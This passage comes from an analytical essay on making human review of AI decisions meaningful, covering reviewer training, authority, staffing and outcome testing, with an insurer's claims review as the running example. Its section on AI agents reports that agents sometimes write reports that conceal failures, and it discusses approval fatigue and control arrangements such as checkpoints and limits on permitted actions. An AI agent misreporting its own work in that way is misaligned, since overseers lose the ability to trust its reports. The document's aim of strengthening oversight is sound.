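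The second screen is slower. It combines ideas from experiments on mammograms, mazes and online shopping, and those ideas may not work together on insurance claims. Before switching, the insurer should have comparable groups of doctors review the same past claims on each screen, and count both the wrongful refusals they catch and the sound decisions they change.

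## Training reviewers for the system's failures

The redesigned screen shows the doctor the patient's notes, but the doctor still has to know what the system tends to miss in them. Failure training covers which mistakes the system makes, how to recognise them, and what to do next. A software course would cover how to open a claim, record a decision and pause the queue, but a doctor could finish it without seeing the system refuse a valid claim.

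Htin illustrates the need for failure training mainly with the Sriwijaya Air crash. The official investigation supports the call for such training, though Htin gets several facts about the crash wrong.

### What the Sriwijaya pilots had practised

Flight 182, a Boeing 737-500, crashed into the Java Sea a few minutes after leaving Jakarta on 9 January 2021, killing all 62 people aboard. During the climb, the autothrottle tried to reduce power, but friction in the mechanism held the right thrust lever in place. The autothrottle pulled the left lever back further to compensate, and the uneven thrust eventually rolled the aircraft left while the autopilot was trying to turn it right.

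AeroInside's *Sriwijaya B735 at Jakarta on Jan 9th 2021, lost height* reproduces much of the analysis by Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT. Their timings give this sequence:

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| **0** | The left thrust lever starts to move back and the right one stays where it is |
| **60** | A safety monitor should now switch off the autothrottle, but does not |
| **68** | The aircraft, which should be turning right, levels its wings and starts to roll left |
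| **83** | A warning sounds, with the aircraft banked 37° to the left |
| **85** | The flying pilot disconnects the autopilot and then turns the control wheel left for four seconds, which makes the roll worse |
| **90** | The autothrottle disengages |

The levers began to separate only 85 seconds before the autopilot disconnected, not the "several minutes" that Htin gives. That was still enough time to notice, since pilots who repeated the flight in a Jakarta simulator recognised that the aircraft was off course.

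Like Htin, the investigators thought the pilots may have trusted the automation too much. But according to TimesLIVE's *Faulty system, poor pilot monitoring contributed to Sriwijaya Air crash* (2022), the maintenance logs contained 65 reports of problems with the autothrottle since 2013. The flying pilot had even recovered the same aircraft from a similar loss of balance between the engines in March 2020, but that experience was evidently not enough to prevent the crash.

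Both pilots had practised recovering from an upset, meaning a departure from the intended flight path or attitude, such as a steep bank. The *PK-CLC Preliminary Report* (2021) dates the captain's last recovery training to May 2019 and the first officer's to July 2019, within the airline's 24-month limit. The captain had also taken a simulator check less than two months before the crash, and the airline's manual required such checks to include a recovery exercise.

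They had much less preparation for preventing an upset. International guidance divides the training into awareness of threats, avoidance at the first sign of trouble, and recovery, but Indonesia's main regulation required only recovery training. A 2018 circular added prevention but accepted a video or group discussion as ground training, and the investigators found no official guidance on teaching it effectively. They concluded that the lack of a national standard may have contributed to the crash. Aviation Safety Network's *Loss of control Accident Boeing 737-524 (WL) PK-CLC, Saturday 9 January 2021* lists this as one of six contributing factors, alongside the unrepaired mechanism and the late safety monitor, so it is uncertain whether better training would have saved the aircraft.

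Htin is right to pick out uneven thrust as a symptom worth drilling. Flight data showed seven earlier occasions when the levers had separated, and none of the pilots the investigators interviewed had noticed until something else alerted them. But Htin presents the missing drill as a reason the pilots could not recover, when the clearer gap was in noticing the problem early. An insurer could make the same mistake by giving its doctors 30 refusals, telling them all are wrong, and asking them to fix each one. The doctors would learn to correct refusals without learning to tell which ones need it.

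The airline's engineers also needed training in how the autothrottle could fail. When its built-in test showed no faults, they signed off the defect without running a further test that was available. A deployer should therefore also train the technical staff who decide whether a reviewer's complaint about the AI is justified.

### The railroad rule

Htin cites Part 243 of the federal regulations for the American railroad rules on automated train control, but that part sets general training standards. The relevant requirements are in section 236.927, which belongs to a group of rules that, according to eCFR, covers safety-critical, processor-based train control systems.

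Under the text published by FindLaw, anyone who helps operate a train under such a system must learn how to detect when the equipment on board is not working properly, what to do with the train, and whom to notify. If the system drives the train fully automatically, the railroad must also:

1. identify every safety hazard that the locomotive engineer (the driver) is expected to deal with;
2. develop failure scenarios from those hazards, including a return to fully manual driving;
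3. train the engineer to operate safely in all of those scenarios and under manual control; and
4. maintain the engineer's manual skills through regular starts and stops by hand, plus a four-hour manual shift, four hours in a simulator, or another method that the regulator approves.

The rule is a good model for the proposed duty because it makes the railroad decide what the human is there to do before designing the course. Htin says the rule's purpose is to prevent over-reliance, but the rule does not mention it. The rule also leaves the frequency of manual practice to the railroad's safety plan, so it does not give deployers a standard interval.

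### Whether failure training works

Training on one kind of failure may not protect people against another. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people operate a simulated industrial process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants saw the aid miss faults, while others were only told that it might fail. Those who had seen the misses relied less on the alarms and made fewer omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. Seeing the misses did not affect how well they checked the aid's diagnoses or how often they made commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice.

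An earlier experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) used the same approach to study wrong diagnoses. Trainees who had experienced rare failures of the aid later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only heard about them, although this did not remove the risk entirely. A hospital needs to show its radiologists both tumours the AI missed and tumours it wrongly reported, because seeing only the misses may not teach them to question the false reports.

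The 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, is more pessimistic about training. It concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Htin cites the review for the concept of automation bias but doesn't mention this conclusion, even though Htin's argument relies on training. Still, training can be worthwhile even if it only reduces errors, as the practice with missed alarms did.

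Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by a system's errors. In the mammogram experiment described earlier (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. The accuracy of the moderately experienced group fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, little better than that of the beginners. The experiment compared radiologists with different levels of experience, not different training, but a hospital should not exempt senior staff from failure training because of their experience.

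People with general training in AI are also vulnerable to its errors. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. Each worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT available. The advice was sound in every case for half the physicians, but the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases for the other half. The physicians given flawed advice scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

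The experiment had no untrained group, so the loss might have been larger without the course. But given the result, a certificate from such a course is poor evidence that a physician will catch a model's mistakes. The experiment did not test training built around the errors of the particular system a physician uses, so the result is weaker evidence about that kind of training.

#### Scepticism and accuracy

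Htin wants trainees to face adversarial scenarios that build "skepticism", which may also make them reject more correct outputs. Suppose that the insurer's doctors review 2,000 refusals a month, of which 200 are wrong, and that training raises their catch rate from 40% to 60% but doubles their false override rate from 3% to 6%:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrongful refusals left** | 120 | 80 |
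| **Wrongful payments added** | 54 | 108 |
| **Total errors** | 174 | 188 |
| **Harm, if a wrongful refusal is five times as bad** | 654 | 508 |

The doctors increase the total number of errors but still reduce the harm by about a fifth. The same training would be a mistake for a deployer whose two kinds of error are equally harmful. In both cases, the deployer has to measure the rates of both kinds of error before it can judge whether the training worked.

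### Losing the skill to review

People may also lose skills they no longer have to use. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that introduced AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5).

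This was an observational study, so something other than lost skill may explain the decline, such as differences between the patients. The doctors were also busier, as the number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The study also doesn't show that less experienced doctors would lose skill at the same rate, or that the loss would continue. Its findings give hospitals a good reason to track how doctors perform without AI, but they are weak grounds for predicting how far that performance will fall.

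How much the loss of unaided skill matters depends on the reviewer's role. A doctor who must find what the AI misses, or take over when it stops working, needs that skill, but an employee who only explains the system's results to customers may not.

#### What unaided practice would cost

The railroad rule's four hours are a starting point for estimating the cost. If the insurer has 20 doctors and an hour of a doctor's time costs $150, giving each doctor four hours of unaided practice every month would cost $144,000 a year. Doing it every three months would cost $48,000 a year.

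If a wrongful refusal costs a patient $350, the price of van Terheyden's blood test, quarterly practice has to prevent about 137 wrongful refusals a year, or 11 a month, to pass the Hand formula. If there are 200 wrongful refusals a month, doctors would have to catch about 6 percentage points more of them than they would without the practice. With monthly practice, they would have to catch about 17 points more. These figures are invented, and they leave out added errors and the harm to patients who go without a test, but they show why an insurer might reasonably choose quarterly practice over monthly.

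Unaided practice on live cases can also harm the people affected. In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% of those without it during the same period. If the AI caused that difference, doing 1,000 examinations without it would leave about 29 more patients with undetected adenomas. The insurer can avoid this harm by having reviewers practise on old claims whose correct outcome it already knows. An endoscopist can practise spotting growths on recorded video, but that won't give them practice handling the instrument.

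### The legal minimum in the EU

Article 4 of the AI Act covers training for all AI systems, including those that are not high-risk. Osborne Clarke compares the wording before and after the July 2026 amendment. Originally, developers and deployers had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures "to support the development" of that literacy, but do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

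The original version required deployers to do their best to achieve a stated result, though not to guarantee it. The amended version requires only supportive measures. Deployers must still consider people's existing knowledge and training, the setting in which they will use the system, and the people it will affect. The duty also covers contractors and others who operate AI on the deployer's behalf. The European Commission must publish practical examples of compliance.

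The act defines AI literacy as the skills and understanding needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. An online course for all staff might satisfy Article 4, but it would not make an insurance doctor better at finding a missed diagnosis. Article 26(2) sets a stricter requirement for reviewers of high-risk systems. An employer that relies on the same course to meet it is taking a risk, because a recruiter can be literate about AI and still not know which applicants the tool ranks too low.

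### A training plan for claims reviewers

The insurer should begin the training with errors its own system has made, because doctors need to recognise those rather than standard examples of AI failure. It can collect these errors from successful appeals, reviewers' corrections and a pilot. For a new system with few known errors, it can ask the developer for examples and create others by altering old claims.

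A training set for its doctors might include these cases:

| Case | What the doctor sees | What the doctor should do |
|---|---|---|
| **Missed evidence** | A refusal based on one diagnosis code, with a relevant symptom elsewhere in the notes | Pay the claim and cite the note |
| **Wrong rule** | A refusal under a rule that does not apply to the patient's plan | Check the plan and pay |
| **Invented evidence** | An AI summary that mentions a test result missing from the file | Disregard the summary, decide from the file and report the error |
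| **Wrongful approval** | An approval of treatment that the plan excludes | Refuse, and send the claim to a second doctor |
| **Sudden change** | A run of similar refusals under one billing code | Pause that code and alert the analyst |
| **Correct output** | A sound refusal that looks harsh | Uphold it |

The trainer should mix cases that contain errors with cases that don't, without saying which are which. Doctors should decide each case before learning the answer, then see any evidence they missed. They should also practise using the pause button and learn what happens to the waiting claims when they press it.

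#### Setting a pass mark

The test needs separate scores for catching errors and for leaving correct outputs alone. One version would use 40 wrong outputs and 60 correct ones that the doctor has not seen before. To pass, a doctor would have to correct at least 24 of the wrong outputs and change no more than two of the correct ones. At those rates, a doctor reviewing the insurer's 2,000 refusals would correct 120 errors and introduce about 60 new ones.

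A doctor with a true catch rate of 60% would, by chance, correct fewer than 24 of the 40 errors more than two times in five. The insurer should therefore offer a second attempt with new cases, and look at which errors the doctor missed as well as how many. People may also be more alert in an exam than on an ordinary afternoon, particularly when 40% of the outputs are wrong instead of 10%. Seeded error tests during normal work would show whether a doctor who found the errors in the exam still finds them.

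Failing the test must have consequences for the reviewer. Under the federal rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *49 CFR 240.211*, a locomotive engineer who fails the skills test may not drive until they pass a re-examination, and supervisors may not test their own skills. The insurer could likewise bar a doctor who fails from live reviews until they pass, and have someone else examine the medical director.

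#### Refreshers and model updates

No experiment described here establishes how often reviewers need a refresher. Sriwijaya's 24-month interval would be hard to defend for claims reviewers, because the decline in the Polish study appeared within three months. The insurer could start with quarterly sessions that include some unaided cases, then lengthen the interval for doctors whose scores hold steady. Each session should use new cases so that doctors can't answer from memory. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Permitting Use of Computer-Based, Three-Dimensional Simulation for Periodic Refresher Training* accepts instructor-led simulation for the hands-on part of brake training, partly because simulation can provide randomised scenarios that are hard to arrange with real equipment.

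A model update can make the doctors' training out of date. Before the insurer switches to a new version, it should run the training cases and a sample of recent claims through it and compare its errors with the old version's. If the new version stops missing symptoms in the notes but starts misreading plan rules, doctors need new examples and a new test before they review its output. If the errors are much the same, a short notice may be enough. When the developer must release an urgent fix before the insurer can retrain its doctors, the insurer can send them the affected claims without the AI's recommendation.

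#### Keeping records

For each doctor, the insurer should record the date of training, the version of the model, the cases used, both scores, the examiner's name and any restriction on the doctor's work. An attendance list would not show whether the doctor could recognise an error. The insurer should also keep the test cases, because a later investigator cannot judge a score of 24 out of 40 without knowing how hard the cases were.

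Doctors also need a quick way to report errors they catch in ordinary work, even harmless ones, and someone has to turn the reports into new training cases. After the flying pilot recovered the plane in March 2020, no one reported the event to Sriwijaya or entered it in the maintenance log.

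## Giving reviewers authority, time and protection

A doctor who has passed the insurer's test can recognise a wrongful refusal but may still be unable to stop it. The refusal letter may already have gone out, or a supervisor may have to approve every payment that goes against the system's recommendation. The doctor may have noticed that colleagues who often disagree with the system get worse appraisals. These obstacles may not appear in the insurer's written policy, which may give doctors full power to overrule the system.

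### Formal and practical authority

Formal authority is permission to reject the system's output, usually given in a policy or job description. A reviewer has practical authority only if using that permission changes the outcome. The reviewer must be able to act before the decision takes effect, without needing an approval that supervisors rarely give and without being penalized for disagreeing.

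In 2018, a lawyer for Amazon told the US National Labor Relations Board that the company's productivity system "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" without input from supervisors. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) recounts that Amazon later denied firing people automatically and said supervisors could override the process. Both statements could be true, because the supervisors' power depended on whether they learned of a dismissal in time and on what happened to a supervisor who cancelled several in a week. From July 2027, a new California law will require employers that rely primarily on such a system's output to have a person corroborate it before they discipline or fire someone. This deals with the timing, but not with what happens to supervisors who often override the system.

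Reviewers who can act in time also need rules that leave them something to decide. Guillaud (2026), in *De la pantomime du contrôle humain*, retells a story from the researcher Antonio Aloisi, who was on the waiting list for a flight that an airline's algorithm had overbooked. Two seats were free, and the staff gave them to the first two people on the list without considering anyone's circumstances. Better training would not have helped, because the procedure already determined who got the seats.

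The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists authority to decide and a working means of override among common assumptions about human oversight. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the regulator asks in its checklist whether operators have authority to override, suspend or disregard automated outputs. An insurer could answer yes by pointing to its internal policy, but it would learn more by checking how many of its last 50 attempted overrides took effect, how long approval took and how often supervisors refused it.

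### How targets take authority away

Suppose a doctor needs 10 minutes to review a refusal, and another 8 minutes to fill in a form if they override it. If the insurer sets a target of 10.5 minutes on average, the doctor can meet it only by overriding no more than one refusal in 16. In the earlier example, one refusal in ten was wrong. A doctor who overrode all the wrongful refusals and no others would average 10.8 minutes and miss the target, while a doctor who upheld every refusal would average 10 minutes and beat it.

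An agreement target has the same effect more directly. If the insurer expects its doctors to agree with 95% of the system's 2,000 monthly refusals, they can overturn only 100 of them. Since 200 are wrong, even doctors who spotted every error would have to let half of them through. A monthly chart that highlights whoever disagrees most may be enough to create this pressure, even if managers never call it a target.

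If doctors have to give reasons only when they disagree with the system, the override form also discourages them from disagreeing. It takes time and leaves a written explanation that a manager can criticise later, whereas a doctor who upholds a wrongful refusal leaves no explanation to criticise. The insurer should ask for a short reason whether the doctor agrees or disagrees. If it wants an extra check, it should apply that check to the more harmful outcome, whether the system or the doctor proposed it. The second doctor in the redesigned claims process provides this check.

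Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and keeping oversight away from anyone who benefits when the AI's output is approved. An insurer can still measure the team's backlog and hire accordingly without ranking individual doctors by speed. Patients suing American insurers have complained of both rushed reviews and reviewers with little freedom to disagree.

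Overworked reviewers may also hand the job to another AI system. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, cites a 404 Media report that several contractors hired to grade OpenAI's answers lost their jobs for using AI to grade them. McClune blames the volume of work, which is plausible, but the firings alone do not show that this was the cause.

### What call workers did with their discretion

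The best field evidence on practical authority comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since 2016, the county's call workers have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool when deciding whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. The tool uses county records to estimate the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years, and displays a score from 1 to 20. For the highest scores, workers had to investigate unless a supervisor approved an exception.

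*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a technical fault that had caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs, so workers sometimes saw wrong scores without knowing it. The researchers worked out the correct scores and found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when an override required a supervisor's approval.

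This result is more encouraging than those of most laboratory experiments on automation bias. One likely reason is that the call workers had heard what the caller alleged, which was information the tool lacked. The result also shows that an approval rule does not always take away a reviewer's authority, since that depends on whether supervisors actually give approval. But the workers still followed some wrong scores. The fault also affected the tool's inputs, so the study is weaker evidence that workers could spot a flaw in the model itself.

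In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues examined four years of decisions at the same hotline and interviewed workers. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children it investigated would have been 20%. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. Workers said they assessed the family's whole situation and allowed for what they saw as the tool's limitations.

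The effect on accuracy was less clear and depended on how the researchers measured it. Removal from home is an imperfect measure because it partly depends on the county's own decisions, including whether to investigate. A smaller racial gap also does not prove that each override was right. Together, the two studies give good reason to let these workers disagree with the score, but they do not show that discretion would help in every job.

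### When overrides make decisions worse

Hiring managers provide a counterexample. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs but let managers hire against its recommendation. Managers who appeared to do so more often, from similar pools of applicants, hired people who left sooner on average. The researchers concluded that managers often overrode the test because they were biased or mistaken, not just because they had information the test did not capture.

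Reviewers can also use overrides to discriminate. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, even participants working with a fair AI let their own prejudices affect their decisions. A recruiter with unlimited freedom to reorder a ranked list could undo the benefit of a fair tool.

The contrast with Allegheny suggests giving reviewers the most discretion where they have relevant evidence that the system lacks. A recruiter who overrides a ranking should be able to give a specific reason, such as a qualification that the tool misread, and a vague reason such as "poor fit" should prompt a question. The employer should also compare overrides across groups of applicants and across recruiters with similar caseloads.

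An employer can protect reviewers from retaliation for disagreeing with the AI in good faith and still retrain a recruiter whose overrides repeatedly disadvantage women. It should apply the same scrutiny to a recruiter who accepts a biased ranking, or agreeing with the AI will again be safer for reviewers.

### The Platform Work Directive

EU law already contains a protection of this kind for one group of reviewers. The Platform Work Directive, formally the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo that organise work through apps. Article 10 requires these companies to:

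- have enough staff to oversee automated decisions and evaluate their effects on workers;
- give those staff the competence, training and authority they need, including authority to override automated decisions;
- protect them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this work; and
- evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved.

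A human must also make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Under Article 11, workers can ask the company to explain an automated decision and to review significant ones. The company must reply to a review request in writing within two weeks.

The directive's ban on punishing reviewers for overrides goes further than the AI Act, which has no equivalent. The directive also usefully requires enough staff, although it sets no minimum time per case. It does not cover the insurer's doctors or an ordinary employer's recruiters, but either organisation could write the same protection into its own contracts.

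It is important to require a human decision before a worker is suspended, because a driver who gets the account back after two weeks has still lost two weeks' income. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third reported that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*).

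Only four member states put the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, and unions warned that some of the others planned to weaken existing labour laws (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*). The four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About ten more had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft.

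A directive does not normally bind a private company until national law puts it into effect. A reviewer at a food delivery company in Berlin therefore cannot yet rely on Article 10 against their employer. Platforms in countries that are late in passing such a law still face other rules. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for firing drivers through automated systems.

### Informed and independent review in the UK

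The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants stronger UK GDPR rules on automated decisions, arguing that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" does not amount to meaningful involvement, according to its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). In its September 2026 report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, the committee also asked the government for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator.

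As Crick (2026) paraphrases it in *Human rights in the loop*, the committee argues that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a UK government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

Crick's addition is necessary. The recruiter in London might read every application before seeing the ranking, and so be informed and independent of the tool. But if the head of recruitment then reverses any choice outside the tool's top ten, the recruiter's independence does not help the applicants.

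The definition of meaningful human involvement matters because, as Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, the safeguards in Article 22C do not apply to decisions with such involvement, even if AI materially influenced them. An employer that wrongly treats its recruiter's role as meaningful may therefore deny rejected applicants a review they are entitled to.

The committee's recommendations are not law. The government's response was due by 14 November but had not appeared by 1 December, when campaigners complained in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). Deployers can already use the committee's test, since nothing prevents them from giving reviewers more independence than the law requires.

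### How many reviewers the work needs

Whether reviewers have enough time is partly a matter of arithmetic:

reviewers needed = (cases × minutes per case ÷ 60) ÷ review hours per person

If the insurer's doctors review 10,000 claims a month at 12 minutes each, they need 2,000 hours. A doctor with 150 hours a month for reviews can handle 750 claims, so the insurer needs 14 doctors. At Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per claim, one doctor could review all 10,000 in three hours and twenty minutes.

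Small changes in the assumptions matter:

| Arrangement | Hours a month | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| **All 10,000 claims, 12 minutes each** | 2,000 | 14 |
| **The same, with a second review of one claim in ten** | 2,200 | 15 |
| **The same as the first, but only 120 review hours per person** | 2,000 | 17 |
| **All 10,000 claims, 18 minutes each** | 3,000 | 20 |
| **All 2,000 refusals and 5% of the 8,000 approvals, 12 minutes each** | 480 | 4 |

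The 150-hour figure is optimistic because it requires nearly seven hours of reviewing every working day. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks and moving people between tasks to limit fatigue. Training, unaided practice and discussion with colleagues also take time, so 120 hours may be more realistic.

The insurer should base the 12-minute figure on a trial. It could give comparable groups of doctors the same past claims, allow each group 6, 12 or 18 minutes per claim, and see when extra time stops helping them catch errors. The trial should include long files, because an average taken from simple claims will leave too little time for complicated ones.

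The number of claims also varies. Fourteen doctors have 2,100 hours between them, so if 12,000 claims arrive in a busy month, either 1,500 wait or the average review falls to 10.5 minutes. The insurer should decide in advance how to handle such months, for example by keeping a few trained doctors in reserve or delaying less urgent claims.

More review time is not always worth the money. At $150 an hour, a 12-minute review costs $30. The trained doctors in the earlier example correct six errors in every 100 refusals they review, so each correction costs $500, more than van Terheyden's $350 test. Under the Hand formula, the insurer might reasonably spend less time on such claims unless going without the test would harm the patient. The same 12 minutes are easy to justify for a $5,000 operation. If a statute requires a doctor to decide, the insurer must comply regardless of these costs.

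The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) accepts that reviewing a sample of outputs may be enough for repetitive processes such as AI-assisted text recognition. That is sensible for scanned forms, where staff can easily correct a misread digit later, but repetition would be a poor reason to review only a sample of refusals of urgent treatment.

### When an AI agent takes many actions

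The staffing calculation is based on one recommendation per case, but an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps using other software, may take dozens of actions on a single claim. It might open the file, search the notes, look up a billing code, apply a rule, draft a letter and send it. A cautious insurer might ask a person to approve every step.

If the agent takes 40 actions per claim, 10,000 claims produce 400,000 requests for approval. At 15 seconds each, these would take about 1,670 hours, more than 80% of the time needed to review every claim properly, yet nobody would have read a patient's file. Each request might look harmless on its own, because the agent looks up a valid code, applies a real rule and drafts a polite refusal. None of the requests would mention the note about bone pain, because the agent never opened it.

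People who approve one prompt after another tend to stop paying close attention, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". AI agents also generate plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them. Experienced software developers cope by assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better logs and explanations would help, but argue that no interface can fully prevent the fatigue of long sessions, so deployers must also change how they organise the work.

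Their paper takes a position and reports no new experiment, so it cannot show which arrangement works best. It does describe several alternatives to approving every step:

| Arrangement | In the claims department | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Checkpoints** | The agent finishes a batch of claims, and a reviewer examines all the changes together | Harm may already have occurred if the actions took effect |
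| **Limits on permitted actions** | The agent can read notes and draft letters but has no access that would let it alter records or send refusals | The insurer has to foresee which actions are dangerous |
| **Review of consequential steps** | The agent stops before sending a refusal, and a doctor decides the claim | Too many stops bring back approval fatigue |

Limits should come first, because they work even when nobody is paying attention. The insurer can then require a doctor's decision before any step that is hard to undo, and use checkpoints for the rest. The agent could pay routine claims itself, and an analyst would review each day's payments as a batch. Doctors would spend 400 hours a month on the 2,000 proposed refusals, about a quarter of the time they would need to approve every step.

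Agents sometimes write reports that conceal failures, so a doctor who reads only the agent's report could approve a refusal based on a search that never happened. The insurer should keep a log of the agent's actions that the agent cannot edit, and link the important steps in the report to that log.

The manager whose backlog the agent is clearing should not be the person who approves its consequential steps, because that manager wants the work finished and every refusal makes the queue longer. The insurer should also set the agent to wait when no doctor is available. If the software treats a request as approved after an hour without an answer, the doctors lose their authority whenever they are busy.

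## Testing whether the collaboration works

An insurer can train its doctors, give them enough time and protect them from retaliation, and still not know whether they catch the system's errors. The right test depends on what the doctors are meant to do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to reduce harm. In a handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, they find wrong outputs and override them. In synergy, they correct wrong outputs and leave right ones alone, well enough that people and AI together do better than either would alone.

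The insurer can test a handover with a drill, switching the system off one morning without warning and checking whether the claims reach the doctors and whether any refusal letters still go out. Error detection and synergy are harder to test because, when a system is usually right, a doctor who reads every file may leave similar records to one who signs everything unread.

### Checklists and outcome tests

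*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking compliance with the AI Act. An auditor with a checklist would confirm that reviewers have had training, know about automation bias and have a stop button. An empirical test would have reviewers oversee the system for a set period and measure whether they detect bad outputs and override them accurately.

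A checklist takes little effort and works well for things a deployer either has or lacks, such as a button for overruling an output. But it doesn't show how reviewers used what the deployer provided. The AI-trained physicians in Pakistan would have passed a training item, yet planted errors still lowered their scores. Longer checklists don't solve this, and Langer and colleagues point out that the possible items are endless, from the reviewer's skills to the maximum length of a shift.

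Empirical tests need staff who can design experiments, which small businesses may not have. Results from one workplace may not hold in another, and nobody has settled whether a deployer should repeat the test after every software update or change of staff. Some requirements also lack an agreed right answer. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that cannot all be satisfied at once.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, for example by adding an empirical test when a checklist gives an unclear result. That seems too lenient, because a fully ticked checklist looks clear even if the reviewers catch nothing. A deployer should use the checklist to rule out hopeless arrangements, then run at least a small outcome test on whatever passes. It should write down its targets before the test because, according to the workshop paper, a deployer can defend almost any arrangement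 afterwards as the best one possible.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* calls procedure "a poor proxy" for the ability to override an AI system. This is a premise supported by the MRI study of automation bias, not a result of the paper's formal model. In the model, a supplier of AI-assisted work signals that it keeps capable people behind the AI by promising to pay its client if the work fails. If the client could prove only half of the failures, the supplier would have to promise twice the loss to compensate the client fully on average. But English courts refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. The model assumes that courts would count keeping capable people as such an interest only where promises of this kind already work in the market.

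The main result is that two different situations can then sustain themselves. In one, courts enforce only compensation for the actual loss, and the promises are no evidence of what the supplier's staff are like. In the other, courts enforce larger sums, and the promises are useful evidence. A deep, long withdrawal of insurance can push a market from the second situation into the first, and restoring the insurance does not normally reverse this. No court is known to have ruled on whether the interest counts. The model's figures are calibrated assumptions, so it cannot show that outcome tests are better than checklists. It does suggest a commercial reason to test, because a client needs a smaller promise when a failure is easier to prove.

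### What an override rate leaves out

A deployer can count overrides without running any test, which makes the override rate a tempting measure. It combines the errors that reviewers catch with the correct outputs that they change:

override rate = c × e + f × (1 − e)

Here, as before, c is the catch rate, e the AI's error rate and f the false override rate. Very different reviews can produce the same figure. In each row of this table, doctors override 200 of 10,000 claims, or 2%:

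| AI error rate | Catch rate | False override rate | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 25% | 0% | 200 | 0 | 600 |
| 2% | 100% | 0% | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 8% | 2% | 2% | 16 | 184 | 968 |

The doctors in the first row miss three-quarters of the errors, and those in the second miss none. Those in the third pick claims at random and leave more errors than they started with.

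Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an external audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises questions about how independent the officers' judgement was. Judging whether the officers disagreed too rarely or too often would require knowing how often VioGén was wrong.

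A high correction rate isn't reassuring by itself either. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking rejection and correction rates alongside the reasons for rejection, the time spent and a qualitative review of cases. A sudden change in the override rate is still worth investigating. If the rate halves the week after an update, the system may have improved, or its mistakes may have become harder to see.

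### Running a seeded error test

Airports already test people who look for rare problems. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a fictional weapon to the X-ray of a bag at unpredictable moments and tells the screener immediately whether they found it. The EDPS recommends the technique as a model for overseeing automated decisions. An insurer could do something similar with fictional claims:

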